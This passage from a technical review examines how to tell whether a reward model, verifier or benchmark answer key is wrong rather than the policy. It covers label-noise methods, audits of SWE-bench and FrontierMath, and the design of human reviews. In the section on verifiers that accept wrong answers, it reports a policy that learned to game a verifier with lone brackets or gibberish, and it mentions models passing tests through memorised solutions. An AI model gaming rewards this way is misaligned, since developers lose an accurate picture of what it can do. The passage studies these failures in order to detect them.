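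$$U(x) = w\big(r(x)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[w\big(r_1(x)\big) + w\big(r_2(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward used in training, $r_1$ and $r_2$ come from two other reward models, and $w$ is the share of the batch that image $x$ beats under a given reward. If an image beats 95 per cent of the batch on the training reward but only 40 and 50 per cent on the other two, $U$ is 0.5. Using ranks makes rewards on different scales comparable. The measure is also one-sided, so it identifies only images that the training reward may overrate.

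The penalty applies only to images with the highest $U$, so the policy can still produce unusual images that all three reward models score highly. The penalty also misses images that all three overrate. GARDO occasionally replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. This allows further improvement, but any overrated style the policy has already learned becomes part of the new reference. The method has been tested on image generators, so its value for language models is less certain.

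Banerjee and Gopalan apply a similar idea to language models. They weight the KL penalty for each answer by the variance $\sigma^2$ of its reward across their ten models, so moving towards an answer the models disagree on is penalised more. In a simulation with very uneven variances, this reduced the standard deviation of the policy's true reward from 0.13 to 0.04 without lowering the average. Their formula for the best policy multiplies each base probability by $\exp(r/\beta\sigma^2)$, which can't be right as printed. Given two answers with the same reward, it favours the one with the lower variance if the reward is 1, but the one with the higher variance if the reward is −1. The derivation leaves out a constant that must be subtracted from the reward before dividing by the variance.

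Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply the same caution to preference labels. They cite estimates that 20 to 40 per cent of the pairs in modern datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. Their method gives each label a weight, which estimates the chance that the label is correct:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Here $p$ is the current model's probability that the labelled preference is right, and $\eta$ is the estimated reliability of the person who gave the label. Training treats the label as correct with weight $w$ and as reversed with weight $1-w$. The estimate $\eta$ then moves towards the average weight of that person's labels. Cao and colleagues combined the method with DPO and three related methods, and reported gains of up to 7.0 percentage points in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

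A correct label can look implausible because the model is wrong. Suppose a model holds a misconception and gives a correct label a probability $p$ of 5 per cent, and the person who gave the label is 80 per cent reliable. The label's weight $w$ is then about 17 per cent. In ordinary training, the label's effect on the model is proportional to $1-p$, or 0.95. Here it is proportional to $w-p$, or about 0.12, so the correction is about an eighth as strong as usual. Other examples that support the misconception can easily outweigh it.

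The problem gets worse if a specialist labels only questions that the model gets wrong. After one full update, the specialist's estimated reliability falls from 80 to 17 per cent. The next label to which the model assigns a 5 per cent probability then gets a weight of about 1 per cent. Because that weight is lower than the model's own probability, training pushes the model away from the specialist's correct answer. This happens whenever the estimated reliability is below one half.

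Cao and colleagues prove that their method recovers each person's true reliability, but the proof assumes that the model's preferences already match the true ones, so it does not apply to a model with a misconception.

$p$ also depends on the training method. DPO bases it on how far training has changed the two answers' probabilities, so every pair starts at 50 per cent and the base model's own ranking has no direct effect. CPO uses the model's probabilities without dividing by the base model's, so by the paper's formulas, a preferred answer that starts 20 nats behind its rival would look almost certainly mislabelled, even if it is behind only because it is longer. Developers who use such a method should correct for length before they discount labels.

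### Tests and verdicts

The table lists the tests in the order a developer would normally run them. The last three take more work and give less certain results.

| Test | Points to the scorer | Points to the model | Points to an artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare per token and across paraphrases | The reward falls sharply when only the wording changes | No verdict; if both numbers hold steady, continue testing | The conflict disappears |
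| Change a fact in the question or answer | The reward stays high when the answer becomes wrong | The reward falls as it should, but the policy favours the wrong version | The policy favours the right version, and only the total log-probability is low |
| Compare other scorers | Scorers with different training rank the answer much lower | Scorers with different training also rank it highly | The scores differ only by a constant |
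| Ask the policy to judge | The policy finds a mistake that others can confirm | The policy accepts a correct answer that it can't produce unaided | The policy accepts the answer and often gives the same one in other words |
| Look inside the scorer | The answer is an outlier, or an auditor flags it | No verdict; a normal result only makes a scorer error less likely | A few ordinary answers are flagged by chance |
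| Cut the reasoning short | A hard question needs very little reasoning to earn the reward | The reward needs most of the reasoning, and the policy rarely gets that far | The question is easy or the reasoning is padded |
| Measure departure from an earlier policy | The policy often makes moves that were almost unknown before | The policy has changed a lot but mostly makes familiar moves | Small differences add up over a long answer |

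## Settling disputed cases with people, proofs and repaired tests

Some conflicts will remain after all these tests. To settle them, someone has to check the answer against a better standard than the policy or the scorer, such as an expert's judgement, a corrected test suite or a formal proof. Several organisations have run checks like this on well-known benchmarks and found that a large share of the tests and answer keys were faulty.

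### Audits of coding and maths benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The model gets a problem description and the project's code, and its solution passes if it satisfies tests the model never sees. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and removing those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

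A second review, which OpenAI published in February 2026, found that many unfair tests had got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's reasoning models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 59.4 per cent of the tasks, or 82 of them, had faults that could make a correct solution fail:

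- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One task asked for a tool to read type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A correct solution that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
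- The other 5.1 per cent had various other faults.

The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which were chosen because o3 repeatedly failed them. Tests that reject correct solutions cause repeated failures, so this selection favours faulty tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of all tasks are faulty, and that a model repeatedly fails 80 per cent of the faulty tasks and 15 per cent of the sound ones. It then repeatedly fails 28 per cent of all tasks, and 57 per cent of those are faulty. These results are close to the real ones, since the 138 tasks were 27.6 per cent of the benchmark and 59.4 per cent of them were faulty. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the full 500, but the audit can't show how many more there are among the tasks that o3 solved.

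Passing the tests wasn't always good evidence either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced it. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. A memorised solution is likely to have high probability under the policy and to pass the tests, so the model's probabilities and the reward would agree even if the model couldn't have solved the problem itself.

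OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). Software engineers, five per task, classed 249 as broken (34.1 per cent). The other 445 tasks did not get the same close review. If 5 per cent of those were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise to about 37 per cent.

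The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3 per cent. If 27.4 per cent of the tasks were broken, a model that failed all of them could have passed at most 72.6 per cent, so the best model must have passed some broken tasks. Weak tests may explain part of this, because they let incomplete solutions through. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents named them in 4.1 per cent.

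Mathematics tests have similar faults. FrontierMath is a set of very hard original problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12. An error in an answer key is especially damaging because the better a model is at the problem, the more reliably it gets marked wrong.

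These audits concern answers that a test or answer key wrongly rejects, but none of them measured how probable those answers were under the model. A rejected correct solution that o3 wrote in most of its 64 attempts would clearly be a probable answer with a low score, but one that it wrote only once might not be. Because the audits focused mainly on unfair rejections, they provide very little evidence about how often an improbable answer with a high score is wrong.

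### Correct answers that verifiers reject

The same faults occur in the verifiers that developers use for training. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer problems from a collection of over 250,000 maths questions, four times each. A popular rule-based verifier compared the answers with the answer key and rejected about 226,000 that were in the required format. Two larger language models then rechecked these, and both judged 87,000 of them, or 38.5 per cent, to be correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the models on one.

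The 38 per cent is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's answers. If the model answered every question four times, the wrongly rejected answers were about 9 per cent of the total. The most common cause of wrongful rejection was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

When a verifier rejects a correct answer, the effect on training depends on the other attempts in the group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, only one is correct, and the verifier rejects it. All eight rewards are 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO. If two attempts are correct and the verifier accepts only one, training makes the other correct answer less probable because of how the model wrote it.

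In an actual training run, the verifier wrongly rejected about 20 per cent of all attempts. Early on, it marked every attempt wrong for half of the questions, though only about 35 per cent of questions had no correct attempt. The researchers had chosen difficult questions, so these rates are probably higher than usual.

Their remedy, TinyV, is a small language model that rechecks only the answers the rules reject. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, it raised accuracy from 58.6 to 68.7 per cent on a benchmark whose answers are hard to check. On three standard benchmarks, accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +1.0 points, but the researchers graded these with the original rule-based verifier, which could have hidden some of the improvement.

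In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based verifiers on answers to questions from four maths datasets, using GPT-4o to judge which answers were correct. When the verifiers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99 per cent of the time. But they accepted only 86 per cent of correct answers on average, and 78 per cent on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, one verifier accepted only 47 per cent of correct answers. A rule may fail to match equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

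They also found that the verifiers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems with answers that are more complicated to write down. A low score on an answer to which the model gives high probability is therefore weaker evidence of an error when the model is strong. Consistent with this, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training with rule-based and model-based verifiers and finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most when the answers are hard to check.

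### Wrong answers that verifiers accept

Huang and colleagues first added a model-based verifier, an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter language model, to recheck answers that the rules had rejected, much as TinyV does. This raised the policy's average score on six maths benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 per cent. They then trained the small model specifically to verify answers. Among the rejected answers in their test set, it recognised 62 per cent of the correct ones, up from 49 per cent, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

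In reinforcement learning, the more accurate verifier gave worse results. After about 450 training steps, its reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's rating of the same answers fell, and the policy's accuracy eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to answer maths problems with a single opening bracket or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The best version before the collapse scored only 55.6 per cent.

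A base model would presumably almost never give a lone bracket as its final answer, so this looks like the failure that Laidlaw and colleagues' view predicts, in which a very improbable answer gets a high score. However, the researchers didn't measure the probabilities.

The researchers then tested many verifiers with 13 kinds of nonsense answer. The specially trained verifier accepted 29.5 per cent of answers that were only an empty symbol, such as a bracket. The ordinary model it was built from accepted 23.6 per cent, yet the policy had never exploited that model in training. They suspect the policy wasn't capable enough to find the weakness. If so, a training run without reward hacking is only limited evidence that a verifier is sound.

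Verifiers that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. xVerify-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, accepted 0.2 per cent of the empty symbols. When the researchers used it to train a policy, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. A developer can run this kind of test in an afternoon, and it covers inputs that a test set of ordinary answers leaves out.

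### Labels that confident models dispute

Unlike the audits above, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) measured the model's confidence. The researchers used four datasets whose labels record whether a text is consistent with its source. They had four language models, each with four prompts, assign probabilities to "consistent" and "inconsistent", and averaged the results. Two of the paper's authors then judged every example on which the models and the label disagreed, without seeing either verdict.

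The table gives the results for 160 examples from each dataset, in per cent. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Disagreements in which the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4 | 16.9 | 43 |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4 | 21.2 | 62 |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5 | 8.1 | 46 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5 | 6.2 | 28 |

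The label was wrong in about 46 per cent of all disagreements, and in more than two thirds of those where the models were more than 95 per cent confident. The second figure roughly matches the earlier formula for combining two independent judgements. If labels are right 87 per cent of the time, a calibrated model that is 95 per cent sure should be right in about 74 per cent of its disagreements with them.

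This is good evidence that confidence can help locate a scorer's errors, at least for yes-or-no questions. The finding doesn't transfer directly to the log-probability of a long answer, which also depends on length and wording. The researchers didn't recheck examples where the models agreed with the label, so their error rates are minimums that exclude any errors the two shared.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for bad questions without using the models' confidence. They check, across many models, whether those that get a question right also tend to score well overall. If weak models usually get it right and strong models usually get it wrong, the answer key may be at fault. Experts who reviewed the flagged questions on nine benchmarks found that up to 84 per cent were flawed.

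The method assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability. It could also flag a sound question that calls for an unusual skill, because a model that is strong overall may lack that skill. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid, and none of the statistics found all 88.

Researchers sometimes report flagged labels as if they were confirmed errors. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a standard tool to estimate the noise in five preference datasets. The tool flagged 1.4 per cent of the labels in one dataset and 47.8 per cent in another. Nobody checked how many of the flagged labels were wrong, and a surprising preference may be genuine. Methods that automatically discount such labels may also treat genuine preferences as errors.

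### Designing a review

A developer who wants to know whether the model's probabilities or the external reward is usually wrong should review answers where the two disagree, in both directions, and answers where they agree. The simplest way is to sort answers into four groups, by whether the log-probability and the reward score are each high or low for that prompt, and review a random sample from each group. The developer should compare answers of similar length.

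Here is an invented example with 100,000 answers, of which people review 100 from each group:

| Group | Answers in the group | Scorer wrong, out of 100 reviewed | Estimated scorer errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable, high score | 2,000 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Probable, low score | 3,000 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Probable, high score | 45,000 | 5 | 2,250 |
| Improbable, low score | 50,000 | 4 | 2,000 |

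The scorer is wrong far more often in the conflict groups, but 64 per cent of its errors are in the other two groups because those are much larger.

The standard error of a rate $p$ estimated from $n$ reviewed cases is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 cases and an error rate near 50 per cent, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies within about 10 points of the estimate. That is precise enough to distinguish a scorer that is wrong in 70 per cent of conflicts from one that is wrong in 40 per cent, but not one that is wrong in 55 per cent from one that is wrong in 45 per cent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

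Combining the estimates in the example shows that the scorer is wrong on about 6.7 per cent of all answers, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the two large groups, so any further reviews should go there if the aim is to measure the overall error rate.

Reviewers should not see an answer's score, its log-probability or the group it came from, because knowing that an answer scored well may lead them to look for reasons to agree. On SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers took the good precaution of forming their own judgement before they saw the automatic analysis. But the filter had flagged every task they reviewed, which may have led them to expect faults. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have reduced that risk and shown how many broken tasks the filter missed.

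Reviewers make mistakes too, and these matter most where real errors are rare. If reviewers give the wrong verdict a share $e$ of the time, in either direction, the rate they report is

$$p\,(1-e) + (1-p)\,e$$

With $e$ at 10 per cent, a true rate of 50 per cent still comes out as 50, but a true rate of 5 per cent comes out as 14. The developer can estimate $e$ by mixing in some cases whose answers are already known, and then solve for $p$. It also helps to have two people judge each case separately and to let them answer "can't tell".

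Once the review has found a faulty test, the developer can repair it and rerun it on all the stored answers. These should include some known to be wrong, because a test that now allows more names and formats may also have started to accept bad solutions.

### Where human review fails

It's easy to look up who the president of South Africa is, but a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Experts reviewed every problem before Epoch AI used it. Epoch then arranged second reviews of a random sample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. The later update addressed errors in 42 per cent of problems. The earlier sample was random, so selection doesn't explain the gap. The definition of an error may have changed between the two reviews, but most likely the second reviewers missed most of the errors.

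In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a full human review would follow. This division of labour seems sensible, because confirming a specific mistake is usually easier than finding one.

Using AI reviewers brings back the problem of shared errors. A reviewer related to the policy may repeat the policy's mistakes and wrongly judge the test to be broken. A company also has some interest in concluding that its models failed because the tests were bad. On SWE-Bench Pro, at least, the engineers classed more tasks as broken than the AI agents did, so the agents don't seem to have been biased in the models' favor.

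Experts don't always fully agree on what counts as a correct answer. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade AI-written proofs, though reviewing a proof normally takes half a year or more. They passed a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, but a few proofs were so close to that line that the final scores were slightly uncertain.

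### What a formal proof certifies

If a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, and the checker has no bug, then the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, however low a probability the model assigned to the proof.

But, as with the automatically translated theorems in the earlier training experiments, the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this when writing a theorem about differences may state something false or much easier than the real problem. Including assumptions that contradict each other is worse, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. A model could then "prove" a famous conjecture in a few lines, and its high score would be misleading even though the proof was valid.

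So people check the formal statement instead of the proof. The statement is usually much shorter, but checking it still takes expertise. Epoch AI has built a benchmark from 68 problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Fifty already had formal versions, and Epoch had AI write the other 18. Those passed an initial review, but Epoch warns that its staff aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain. It checks submissions with Comparator, which Lean's developers designed to withstand deliberate cheating, but this tool doesn't check whether a problem was translated correctly.

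A rejected proof is also weak evidence against the theorem, because the checker has found a fault in only one argument for it. Often the idea behind the proof is sound and a single step needs repair.

Outside mathematics, the hard part is specifying a good answer. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, and requires a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. That is easy to add for sorting, but nobody knows how to write such a specification for helpful medical advice or a fair summary, so disputes about those still depend on human judgement.
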